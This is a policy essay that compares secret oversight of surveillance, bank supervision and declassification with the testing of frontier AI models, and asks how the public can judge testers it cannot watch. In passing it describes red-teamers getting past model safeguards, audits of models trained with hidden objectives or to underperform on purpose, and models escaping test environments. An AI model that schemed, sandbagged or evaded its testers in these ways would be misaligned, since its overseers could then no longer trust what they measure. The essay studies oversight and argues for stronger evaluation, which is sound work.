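The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a federal agency whose members can read classified material on counterterrorism programmes. In its January 2014 report on the phone records programme, the board's majority wrote that, after classified briefings, it had "not identified a single instance" of a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report* quotes this passage and the majority's view that the programme lacked a viable legal foundation and should end.

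Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. Brand argued against judging a preventive programme simply by whether it had already been the key to stopping an unknown attack. She had a point, since a safeguard can be worth keeping even if the threat it guards against hasn't yet arisen. But over seven years the NSA had searched the phone records in many terrorism investigations, and the majority found that the results mostly duplicated what the FBI could learn by other means. At some point a record like that has to count against a programme, because otherwise its defenders could justify keeping it indefinitely.

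In July 2014 the same five people reported on Section 702 and found it valuable. In about 30 of the cases they reviewed, it had provided the first clue to an unknown terrorist or plot, and in about 20 it had helped an existing investigation. They judged the core of the programme lawful, though they thought some parts came close to the constitutional limit. PCLOB said it had planned a single study of both programmes, then realised that each needed its own report. The figure of 54 had combined the two programmes' successes, which hid how much less the phone records programme had contributed.

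PCLOB's January and July reports together don't fit the suspicion that the majority disliked surveillance and would have condemned any programme, which a reader might form from the January report alone. Nor do they fit the suspicion that the agencies had won over the board, which the July report alone might raise. In the worked example of the captured reviewer, one adverse finding was enough to prove honesty, but that example left out reviewers who condemn everything, as real agencies often accuse their critics of doing. PCLOB's two verdicts concerned the same agency and came less than six months apart, so a change of membership can't explain the difference.

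A board that only wanted to look balanced could also have issued one verdict of each kind, so the reasons behind the verdicts mattered too. The January report was 238 pages long, according to Free Government Information, and examined a handful of investigations in detail.

Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015 and replaced it with a narrower one, in which phone companies kept the records. After the NSA had shut down the replacement, PCLOB reported that it had cost about $100 million in four years and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have. Most secret programmes could publish their cost and number of unique leads without exposing a source, and the public would learn much more from those two figures than from a total of "events".

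### The board loses its members

PCLOB is designed to have five members, no more than three of them from the president's party, and needs three for a quorum (Axios, *White House asks key government privacy watchdogs to resign*, 2025). In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. Those three had been the majority in 2023, when PCLOB recommended requiring court approval for the government's searches for Americans' messages in Section 702 data.

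Two of them sued. Judge Reggie Walton, who had once presided over the surveillance court, ruled in their favour that May, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). In July an appeals court put his ruling on hold. The D.C. Circuit's order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) points out that the law creating PCLOB "contains no language restricting the President's removal power".

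The D.C. Circuit then put the appeal on hold pending a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*). On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided that Trump could remove a commissioner (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). It did so even though the commission's statute limited removals, so the ruling looks bad for members of the privacy board, whose statute has no such limit. The appeal still seemed open on November 13, when James (2026) argued for the dismissed members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

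PCLOB's staff have kept publishing. In April 2026 they found that Section 702 remained valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance. They also worried that the FBI was searching the data for information about Americans too rarely, and that hesitant agents might miss threats. Such searches fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. A civil liberties advocate called the result "a BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

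The staff may well be right about the programme's value, since the full board reached a similar view in 2014. But outsiders can't see the plots agents foiled or the threats they missed because they didn't search, so readers have to rely on the people making the claim. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists the staff's findings beside an op-ed by Williams urging Congress to renew Section 702. Members who disagreed in 2014 could publish dissents, but the public can't know what the three dismissed members would have written in 2026.

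The staff can still be critical, and in a later report they concluded that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity". That is some evidence of independence, though the report didn't concern a power that the administration was asking Congress to keep. In November the Attorney General and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA wrote to Congress asking it to restore Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

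One part of PCLOB's design did work. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* points out that without a quorum, the staff or the remaining member can issue a report, but not as a report from the Board. The April findings were therefore published as a staff report. An AI overseer should have the same rule, because a president who removed critics from the body would then at least lose the use of its name.

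### What AI testers say they have fixed

Companies and governments now make claims about AI testing that resemble the early claims about surveillance, though on a smaller scale and with better support. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that the American testing centre, CAISI, had found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online for its users. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also said that Britain's AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to changes.

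The same month, Anthropic credited both bodies with testing early versions of its safeguards before release and with discoveries, one of which led it to restructure part of the system. It did not say how many discoveries they had made or how long repairs took. In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found a general way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. However, the time its experts needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

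Not all of this was prevention, because customers were already using ChatGPT Agent when OpenAI fixed the flaw. CAISI had early access to the product, but it attacked the released version.

OpenAI's statement is more credible than Alexander's 54 events in one respect, because the company was admitting flaws in its own product and had little reason to invent them. But it had a reason to be selective about which flaws it mentioned, since a flaw fixed in a day makes a company look more diligent than one that took three months to fix. Outsiders depend more on what companies choose to disclose now that CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments.

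An outsider can fairly conclude that government testers find weaknesses the companies' staff have missed, and that OpenAI can act quickly on a report, but can't tell how many weaknesses remain. A dozen reports could cover nearly all of 14 weaknesses or a small part of 140. If next year's count is lower, the models may have improved or the testers may have had less time. When a developer announces a repair, as OpenAI did with the patches that METR hadn't verified, the announcement doesn't show that the weakness is gone.

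The British figure of seven hours is more informative than a count of fixes because it measures how much work an attacker would need. But it is only one comparison between two models, and it depends on the testers' skill. A less able team would take longer and make the same safeguards look stronger.

### Measuring the testers

Outsiders can learn how good a secret tester is without seeing its findings. The simplest method is to count near misses, when a safeguard failed but nobody was hurt. American pilots have reported theirs to NASA since 1976, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. AI developers could publish how often a model got out of a test environment or staff found a monitor switched off.

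These counts are useful for learning but poor for comparing companies. A rising number may mean more failures or more honest reporting, and a company that expects punishment for a high number can lower it by narrowing the definition of what it counts. An outside body should write the definition and occasionally check a company's count against its internal logs.

Before each release, a tester can also record a forecast, such as the chance that somebody will publish a general way around the model's safeguards within 90 days. The usual score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower average scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

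Forecasts like these can let the public find out that an all-clear was wrong before there is a disaster. A tester could improve its score by choosing questions with obvious answers, so somebody else should set the same questions for every model. Catastrophes are too rare for forecasts of them to be scored. A tester that forecasts lesser events well probably also judges the risk of catastrophe well, but that is an assumption.

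Repeat reviews need more staff. After the tester finishes a year's work, an outside body draws a few models at random, and a second team reviews them without seeing the first team's results. The overlap between the two teams' findings gives an estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose the first team found 12 weaknesses in a model and the second found 10, with six found by both. The second team caught half of what the first team found, so it probably caught about half of all the weaknesses, which makes the total about 20. Together the teams found 16, so they missed about four.

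The estimate will be too low if both teams look in the same places, which is likely if they trained together or use the same tools. The tester could also manipulate the check by choosing a second team that is friendly or too weak to find what the tester missed. But the published result is only a few numbers, none of which would help an attacker.

The most direct way to measure a tester's performance is to plant faults and count how many the tester catches. When undercover American investigators tested airport screeners this way, they got mock weapons and explosives through in 67 of 70 attempts, according to results leaked in 2015. The public learned more about the screeners from these results than from years without a hijacking.

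AI researchers have tried this on a small scale. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access, failed. Later that year the British institute ran a similar exercise with models trained to underperform on purpose, and its detection team couldn't reliably tell those models from ordinary ones.

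Suppose a third party plants 20 faults in the course of a year and the tester reports 17 of them. The catch rate is 85%, but 20 is a small number. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of faults and *z* is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With these numbers, the interval is (0.946 ± 0.184) ÷ 1.192, or about 64% to 95%. A legislature could be fairly sure that the tester catches most faults of the planted kind, but not that it is better than a rival that caught 15. Catching 170 of 200 would narrow the interval to between 79% and 89%, but there aren't enough frontier models in a year to hide 200 convincing faults.

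The third party also has to include some clean models, because a tester that flags everything would catch all 20. The planted faults have to be realistic too, because a fault added by brief extra training may leave traces that a natural one doesn't. Testers who learn to look for those traces will score well without getting better at finding natural faults. A developer could tip off the tester, and a third party that wants the programme to look good could plant easy faults. Having different people plant the faults each year would help with both problems.

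Planted faults can test a tester's honesty as well as its skill, provided that it can't tell them from real ones and so can't hide only the real ones. A tester that can find 85% of faults but hides half of what it finds to please developers would report 42.5% of planted faults on average. It would report 17 or more out of 20 less than once in 5,000 tries.

This works only until someone reveals the planted fault. Nobody will let a fake fault delay a real release, so the third party has to disclose it before officials decide whether to approve the model. If the tester's superiors bury findings after that point, the tester can score 20 out of 20 and the public will still hear nothing about the real faults.

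## Bank stress tests: publishing results from confidential supervision

American bank supervisors also keep most of their findings confidential, as the law generally requires. But in May 2009 they published each bank's results from a confidential review, and investors mostly believed them. European supervisors published their own stress test results in 2010 and 2011, and within months governments were rescuing banks that had passed.

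### What bank examiners keep secret

Examiners can read a bank's loan files, internal reports and board papers, and question its staff. They write up the problems the bank has to fix. They also use the CAMELS system to rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The bank learns its rating but can't announce it, even if the rating is good.

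Peter Conti-Brown, who co-wrote a history of American bank supervision, describes three legal grounds for keeping bank examinations secret in Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*. Congress made it a crime for examiners to disclose what they find, and exempted examination reports from the Freedom of Information Act. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also claims to own this information, even when a bank produced it. Under that theory, a bank that publishes its own examination falls under the statute against stealing public money. Conti-Brown finds this theory much less credible than the other two grounds.

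Supervisors have two main reasons for secrecy. The first is that disclosure could cause a run. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so if depositors hear that examiners have rated it poorly and enough of them withdraw their money, the bank can fail even if its problems were fixable. The second is that bankers will tell examiners less if they expect their worries to be published. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* accepts that investors would like to see routine examinations, but warns that publishing them could make it harder for supervisors to collect the information.

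Confidential supervision prevents outsiders from judging the examiners. The banking lawyer Margaret Tahyar told a Senate committee that secrecy can be "a shield" against holding supervisors accountable, and she also pointed to a rise in leaks (Tahyar, 2019). Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution supports publishing each bank's overall rating, which most banks oppose. According to American Banker's *Leaks reignite debate over banks' confidential supervisory information*, he argues that regulators already publish the total assets of troubled banks every quarter, and that this figure would reveal the downgrade of a very large bank.

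The reasons for secrecy also weaken as records age, yet the records stay secret. Conti-Brown and his co-author met agency lawyers who believed the law barred them from sharing records more than a hundred years old, even though releasing them would not start a bank run.

### Nineteen banks in 2009

In early 2009 investors didn't know which large American banks could survive the recession. The Fed and two other agencies tested the 19 largest bank holding companies to find out whether each had enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

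1. In February the agencies published two scenarios. In the harsher one, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, house prices fell by 22%, and unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010.
2. Each bank estimated its losses and income over two years. Supervisors compared the estimates across banks and changed the ones they thought too hopeful.
3. On April 24 the agencies published their method and gave the banks preliminary results in private.
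4. On May 7 they published each bank's results by name, including its losses on each type of loan and any shortfall of capital.
5. Banks that were short had until June 8 to produce a plan and until November 9 to carry it out.

Keith Hennessey, a former White House economic adviser, doubted that the regulators could keep the results quiet between the third and fourth steps. In *Should bank stress test results be public* (2009), he favoured publication because he saw a small chance of a panic and a much larger chance of somewhat better informed markets. His doubt was justified, because before the release, Auto Remarketing's *Fed Banking Supervisors Offer Update on Capital Assessment of 19 Bank Holding* (2009) repeated a report that Bank of America might need $34 billion, almost exactly the figure later published.

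Newspaper headlines collected by beSpacific reported that losses could reach $599 billion and that ten banks needed a combined $75 billion in capital. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately, but only one of the ten, the car lender GMAC, went back to the Treasury for more money.

Wells Fargo, one of the ten, sold more than $8 billion of new shares the day after the results. The sale showed investors' confidence, but bank shares had been rising since early March for several reasons. The Fed had announced that it would buy more than $1 trillion of bonds, the government was guaranteeing new bank debt, and accounting rules on the value of troubled assets had just been relaxed. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who joined the Treasury in 2009, has said that the test "restored market confidence in bank health" (Federal Reserve (2025)). The test probably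 helped, but nobody can say how much of the recovery it caused.

Better evidence comes from differences between the banks. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the New York Fed compared each bank's share price with the price they would expect given movements in the wider market. Investors had mostly worked out in advance which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. When the results came out, the shares of banks with larger shortfalls than expected did worse. A general recovery would have lifted all the banks, so it can't easily explain that pattern. Investors learned something from the results and believed them enough to trade on them.

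The Wall Street Journal soon reported that banks had argued their shortfalls down in private, and that Citigroup's had dropped from about $35 billion to $5.5 billion. Part of the reduction was legitimate, since the Fed agreed to count capital from deals already under way. But the published summary gave only the final numbers, so readers couldn't see that the figures had changed. An AI developer in the same position would surely bargain too.

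Within a year, people could compare the test's assumptions with what had happened. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, worse than the 8.9% in the harsher scenario, so critics were right that the scenario was mild. But the regulators had also assumed that banks would lose 9.1% of the value of their loans in two years, a higher rate than in the 1930s, and actual losses were generally lower. Outsiders could see that the scenario was mild and the loss estimates harsh only because the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) published both.

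### Banks that passed and then needed rescue

| Test | Banks tested | Banks found short | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2009 | 19 | 10 | $75 billion |
| European Union, July 2010 | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion |
| Ireland, March 2011 | 4 | 4 | €24 billion |
| European Union, July 2011 | 90 | 8 | €2.5 billion |

Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed the European stress test of July 2010. Four months later, largely because of losses at the country's banks, the Irish government had to ask the European Union and the International Monetary Fund for a rescue. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed with a capital ratio of about 10% under stress, against a pass mark of 5%. By October it was being broken up, and Belgium had agreed to nationalise its Belgian arm.

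The European scenarios left out the danger investors were most worried about, a government default. The 2010 test applied losses to government bonds that banks meant to trade, but not to the much larger holdings they planned to keep. Both tests also measured banks' capital but not their ability to keep borrowing. Dexia passed, and the result may have been accurate about its capital, but the bank had financed long-term bonds with short-term loans and collapsed when lenders stopped renewing the loans.

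European supervisors also had less freedom to fail a bank. National authorities did much of the work of testing their own banks, and a bad result would have embarrassed them and left their government to cover the shortfall. The US Treasury could afford that, but Ireland's government could not, and there was no common European fund ready to recapitalise banks. Supervisors have a strong reason not to discover that a bank needs capital when they have no money to provide it.

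The Irish test of March 2011 is the most useful comparison, because two of its four banks had passed a stress test eight months earlier. Ireland's central bank hired outside consultants, published detailed forecasts of loan losses, and found that all four banks needed more capital, €24 billion in total. Property prices had kept falling since the earlier test, so the change of method doesn't explain the whole difference. But by then Ireland's rescue loan included up to €35 billion for the banks, and it is hard to believe that the supervisors would have announced such a large shortfall without money available to cover it.

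Publishing detailed results can partly make up for a flawed verdict. In 2011 the European Banking Authority published some 3,000 figures for each bank, including its holdings of each country's bonds, so analysts could apply their own losses to Greek debt and judge the banks for themselves. They couldn't do this in June 2020, when the Fed published only combined results for its analysis of how banks would cope with the pandemic. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti, in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, had objected beforehand that "the main point of a supervisory stress test is disclosure". If investors know that some banks are weak but not which ones, they may pull their money from all of them.

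### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Its published accounts had already shown about $15 billion of unrealised losses, nearly as much as its capital, but they didn't include the 31 open findings supervisors had against it, about three times as many as at similar banks.

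Seven weeks later the Fed published a review of its own conduct. Shearman's *The regulatory post mortem reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* describes the material released with it as "a trove of confidential supervisory information". The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first. It also concluded that its supervisors hadn't fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and hadn't done enough to get the problems they found fixed.

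According to the file, examiners sent the bank six findings in November 2021 about how it managed the risk of running out of cash, but they kept rating its liquidity satisfactory. They began preparing an enforcement agreement in the summer of 2022 and still hadn't issued it when the bank failed. Someone who had read only the accounts would have blamed the bank. The file showed that the examiners had noticed a good deal but acted too slowly, a problem that needs a different remedy from a failure to notice.

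Barr led the review, although he had been in charge of the Fed's supervision for the last eight months before the bank failed. Still, American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed on the failure of Silicon Valley* called the Fed "unflinching" about its own failures, but criticized it for blaming looser rules for midsize banks rather than its own interest rate increases. The Fed's inspector general carried out a separate review, which put the cost to the deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion. A Fed official said its findings "reinforce the results" of Barr's, according to beSpacific. In September 2025 Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, said that the Fed was conducting another post-mortem (PwC's *Our Take* (2025)).

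It is unclear whether earlier publication would have saved the bank. Publication in 2021 might have frightened depositors into leaving gradually, while the bank could still sell the bonds without a large loss, or it might have started the run sooner.

The Fed released its file on Silicon Valley Bank because the bank had failed, so the file is a biased sample of the Fed's work. Examiners may also have left findings unresolved at many banks that survived, or Silicon Valley Bank may have been an unusually bad case. Releasing files on a few randomly chosen healthy banks, after some delay, would help people tell which.

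### When disclosure does harm

In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed*, Goldstein and Sapra (2013) reviewed the economic theory. They think disclosure is beneficial overall because it promotes financial stability, but describe four ways it can backfire.

Publishing stress test results can prevent banks from insuring each other against losses. Suppose ten banks have $5 billion of capital each, and one of them is about to lose $10 billion, but nobody knows which. If they agree to share the loss, each pays $1 billion and all ten survive. If a regulator names the losing bank before they agree, the other nine have no reason to share the loss, and the tenth fails.

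Disclosure can also distort banks' decisions, as managers start to run the bank to do well on the test. Investors and depositors can overreact to a published result because each has to guess how the others will respond to it. And if traders rely on the official results and stop doing their own research, supervisors learn less from market prices.

Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests* reports that Goldstein and Sapra therefore advise regulators to keep the test models secret, so that banks don't "study to the test", but to publish each bank's exposures by type of asset, country and maturity. Outsiders could then judge whether a bank had cheated to pass.

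The Fed has now decided to publish the models as well. Since 2020 its annual test has determined how much capital each large bank must hold. The required buffer is the fall in the bank's capital ratio under stress plus a year's planned dividends. If a bank's ratio would fall from 12% to 9% and its planned dividends equal 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, it needs a buffer of 3.5%. For a bank with $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, that is $17.5 billion, and a small change in the Fed's equations can change the amount by $1 billion or more.

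Banks reasonably wanted to know how the Fed arrived at such a large figure. Their trade groups sued in December 2024, and in May 2025 the Fed agreed to disclose its models (*Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*). Bowman said the programme had always had "limited transparency" and no meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal (2025)).

The Fed's staff proposed to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of every model, along with the model's limitations, and to invite comments each year on the scenarios and on any material change to a model. Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability of the Board's stress*, expected this to improve the models and help banks plan. They conceded that it could delay changes while risks built up, or lead to a "model monoculture" in which every bank sees risk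 the way the Fed does.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, voted against the proposal to publish the stress test models. He expected banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimated. He also predicted that the tests would become steadily easier, because banks would complain about every assumption that raised their capital requirements and keep quiet about the ones that were too generous. He calculated that new models for credit, market and operational risk would already raise the banks' projected capital by about $115 billion. The staff answered that a stricter model of banks' revenue would roughly offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely partly on the industry's own estimates.

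Barr cited a precedent in American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*, arguing that stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became "formulaic" and missed growing risks before 2008. According to Hintze (2026), even Randal Quarles, who favoured more openness when he ran the Fed's supervision, admitted in 2018 that banks might choose trades to do well on the test.

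The proposed timetable reduces the danger, because the staff would base each test on the banks' holdings as of September 30 and publish the draft scenarios around October 15, too late for a bank to rearrange most of those holdings. The models are harder to protect because a bank can study them all year and, as Barr pointed out, the Fed can't take them back once they are published.

In February 2026 the Fed froze the banks' buffers until 2027 while it considered the comments on its models. Barr dissented, preferring buffers based on the banks' current risks (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, 2026). In June all 32 banks in the 2026 test stayed above the minimum despite hypothetical losses of nearly $708 billion (Federal Reserve, *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test*, 2026). On September 30 the Fed adopted the changes to the test by six votes to one (Campbell,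 *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). It also decided to average each bank's results over two years. The rule took effect on November 2, but the first test with the new models will be in 2027, so nobody knows yet how much the banks will game it.

Banks are entitled to understand a calculation that can cost them billions, but Barr is probably right that some will exploit it. A compromise would have been to publish each year's equations after the test and change some of them before the next one.

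### A public summary people could believe

An AI overseer could copy a good deal of what made the 2009 results believable.

| Part of the summary | American banks, 2009 | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Named subject | Each of the 19 banks | The developer, the model and the exact version tested |
| Stated test | Scenario and method | The kind of misuse or failure tested, the testers' time and access, and the pass mark |
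| Possible failure | Ten banks came up short | Every verdict, including failures that the developer later repaired |
| Consequences | Six months to raise capital | A deadline for repairs, and limits on the model until then |
| Later checks | Losses by type of loan | Forecasts that outsiders can score, and a date for releasing more evidence |

In such a summary, the overseer might report, to use invented figures, that five testers spent 400 hours trying to get round the safeguards of a particular version of a model and succeeded after 60 hours. The overseer had announced in advance that the safeguards must hold for 200 hours to pass. The developer made repairs, a second team failed to get through in 250 hours, and the overseer then allowed the release. The overseer estimates a 15% chance that somebody will publish a general way round the safeguards within 90 days. An attacker could not learn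 from this summary how the first team got in.

The pass mark has to be set before the results are known. Otherwise the developer will argue about it afterwards, as the banks did about their shortfalls, and the overseer can always find a standard that the model meets. Some models also have to fail occasionally. Ten of the 19 banks failed, which made the nine passes more credible, just as a single adverse finding raised belief in the reviewer in the worked example.

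The test also has to include the danger people are worried about. Silicon Valley Bank would not have faced the Fed's stress test until 2024, and it might well have passed the 2022 or 2023 test had it taken one, because those scenarios assumed falling interest rates. An AI overseer should therefore list the important dangers it didn't test. If it examined a model's hacking skills but not whether the model might deceive its developer, it should say so plainly near the top of the summary.

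The Treasury's promise of capital has no exact equivalent in AI oversight, but an overseer needs something less drastic than a ban. If millions of people already depend on a model, officials who can only approve it or shut it down will be tempted to approve it. They could instead be given the power to order the developer to switch off one capability, or to return customers to an older version while it makes repairs. A small public fund for urgent retesting would also help, so that a shortage of testers doesn't lead officials to approve the repair without proper checks.

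The comparison with banks fails most clearly on measurement. Bank supervisors have a common unit, money, so they can add losses on mortgages to losses on credit cards, and a bank that is $5 billion short can raise $5 billion. AI overseers have no common unit for a model's skill at finding software flaws and its knowledge of dangerous viruses, and they can't order a developer to increase safety by 20%. Any pass mark, including the 200 hours above, involves a judgment about how much danger to accept, and an accountant could not check that judgment.

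Publishing weaknesses is also riskier for AI, because it can help attackers exploit them. Announcing that a bank would suffer badly in a property crash may start a run on the bank, but it doesn't make property prices fall. If a government backs the bank, its supervisor can publish a capital shortfall while the bank is still raising the money. An AI overseer will often have to wait until the weakness is fixed, and if the model is already on sale, the public will be using it in the meantime.

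Bank losses also come to light fairly quickly. Banks publish accounts every quarter, unemployment figures come out every month, and Dexia's pass looked clearly wrong within three months. A wrong verdict on an AI model might never be discovered, because someone the model helped might give up or be caught for other reasons, or because the model's fault might appear only in circumstances that haven't arisen yet. Forecasts of smaller events can only partly replace quarterly accounts.

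## Releasing secret findings years later

A government can let officials work in secret and open their records later. Reviewers who expect outsiders to read their files one day have a reason to be careful and honest now. The Federal Reserve opened its file on Silicon Valley Bank within two months of the bank's failure, but many secret records stay closed for decades.

The political scientist Michael Colaresi argues for delayed disclosure in *Democracy Declassified* (2014). A democracy needs secrets to deal with its enemies, but it also needs public support for its security policy. People will be reluctant to give it if they suspect officials of using secrecy to hide incompetence or corruption. Colaresi would let the executive keep its secrets for a while and give outside institutions the power to investigate afterwards. In Good Authority (2014), he quotes former CIA director William Colby,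 who wrote in 1976 that holding intelligence agencies to account should "strengthen American intelligence".

### Evidence from international disputes

Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, compared democracies by their freedom-of-information laws on national security, their legislatures' powers of oversight and the freedom of their press. He then looked at how they fared in international disputes, using a Bradley-Terry model, a method also used to rank sports teams. The model gives each country a strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of both. If better oversight raised a country's strength from 1 to 1.5 against an opponent of strength 1, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 60%. (These numbers are invented.)

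Colaresi found that democracies with stronger oversight were more likely to win disputes. According to *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018), his book also links such oversight to higher military spending and more support for military action. But the article notes that one of his central claims, that these countries can keep more secrets in the short term, still lacked empirical support.

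The evidence for delayed disclosure is weaker than these results suggest. Colaresi's measure includes press freedom, and a free press can expose a secret the next morning, so the measure covers much more than release years later. Countries with strong oversight may also win more disputes because they have better allies or choose their disputes more carefully. Helga Hernes, who once headed Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, points out that such committees mostly watch surveillance of a country's own citizens and rarely deal with foreign policy. If so, it isn't obvious how they would help a country win foreign disputes.

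### Three releases compared

| | Radiation experiments | CIA interrogation | Surveillance court opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The president | A Senate committee, after a fight with the CIA over cuts | The Director of National Intelligence, under a 2015 law |
| Delay after the events | About 20 to 50 years | About 7 to 12 years | Often months, sometimes over a year |
| What the public didn't get | Lost and destroyed records | More than 6,000 pages, and many names | Operational details and some whole opinions |
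| What changed | An apology, some compensation and new rules on research | A law limiting interrogation methods | Limits on FBI searches |

The radiation experiments, Pozen's example of a deep secret, took several attempts to expose. A House subcommittee published the report *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* in 1986, to little effect. In November 1993 a New Mexico newspaper identified some of the patients whom doctors had injected with plutonium in the 1940s. Two months later President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate experiments from 1944 to 1974, according to its *Executive summary and guide to final report*. The Department of Energy says he also ordered every federal agency to search its records.

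The committee collected hundreds of thousands of pages of records and published a 925-page report in October 1995. The records included a 1947 memo in which an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered that documents on human experiments be kept secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The committee concluded that the secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more harm than the radiation, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). Nobody can compare those harms precisely, but the memo makes it hard to defend the secrecy as a security measure.

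Clinton apologised, and in 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million over the injection of plutonium or uranium into 12 people, nearly all of whom had died by then.

The Senate Intelligence Committee began its study of CIA interrogation in March 2009, after learning that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. It approved the full report 9 to 6 in December 2012, then voted 11 to 3 to publish the summary, according to Techdirt's *Senator Wyden Responds To CIA Defenders Distorting The Truth About CIA Torture* (2014). The CIA's objections delayed publication. Common Dreams' *Democracy vs CIA* (2014) reports that the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, accused the CIA of monitoring her staff's computers and removing documents. The agency's inspector general later found that CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's files.

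The committee published about 500 pages on December 9, 2014. Its staff had checked 20 successes that the CIA often cited to defend the programme and found each claim wrong in some fundamental respect. As with the NSA's 54 events, only someone with access to the files could have checked these claims.

Only Democrats had taken part in writing the report. LSE's *The Senate's CIA torture report marks a return to democratic accountability* (2014) argues that this hurt the report's credibility, but calls the Republicans' refusal to take part irresponsible. Readers couldn't settle the dispute themselves because the full 6,700-page study remained secret, as World Politics Review noted. In a Pew poll that month, 42% of Americans thought publishing the summary was the right decision and 43% thought it was wrong.

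Colaresi was also disappointed, because the summary had taken more than five years to appear and nobody had been punished. He thought future torturers could expect to go unpunished too, with their names blacked out. He ranked the United States first among democracies in 1975 for its powers to investigate security policy after the event, but only in the middle by 2005. Still, in 2015 Congress limited interrogators to the methods in a published Army manual. President Obama had ordered this in 2009, but a later president could have withdrawn his order without Congress.

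Surveillance court opinions come out much faster. Since 2015 the Director of National Intelligence has had to review for release every opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law. Officials can black out passages or publish a summary instead of the opinion. In an April 2022 opinion, the court described an FBI search of Section 702 data for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The government released the opinion 13 months later, while Congress was debating whether to renew the law. Congress restricted the FBI's searches in 2024, probably in part because of the release.

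That 2024 law also gave officials 180 days to finish each review, but the period starts when they begin the review, not when the judge rules. An official of the executive branch, which is a party to every case, still decides what to cut. The court's March 2026 opinion on compliance problems was still secret about half a year later, when EPIC sued to obtain it.

### Dates, events and appeals

An American official who classifies a document must set a date or event that will end the secrecy, normally within 10 years and at most 25. An event works well when the need for secrecy has a natural end, such as the end of a military operation. Records of permanent historical value open automatically at 25 years unless an exemption applies, and some can stay closed for 50 or 75. But the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors classification, found in its report on 2023 that seven of 38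 agency guides fell short on setting a date or event (ISOO, 2024).

Anyone can ask an agency to review a classified document for declassification. If the agency refuses or misses its deadline, the requester can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the national security adviser's staff. They decide by majority vote, and only the president can reverse their decisions.

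The panel often overrules agencies. In its first two years it released all or part of 81 of 96 documents (84%), according to the National Archives' *Federal Panel Orders Declassification of Selected Cold War Era Documents* (1998). By 2019 it had decided on 3,168 documents, releasing 998 in full and 1,367 in part, or 75% in total (ISCAP, 2019). In the 2024 financial year it released all or part of 26 of 33 documents.

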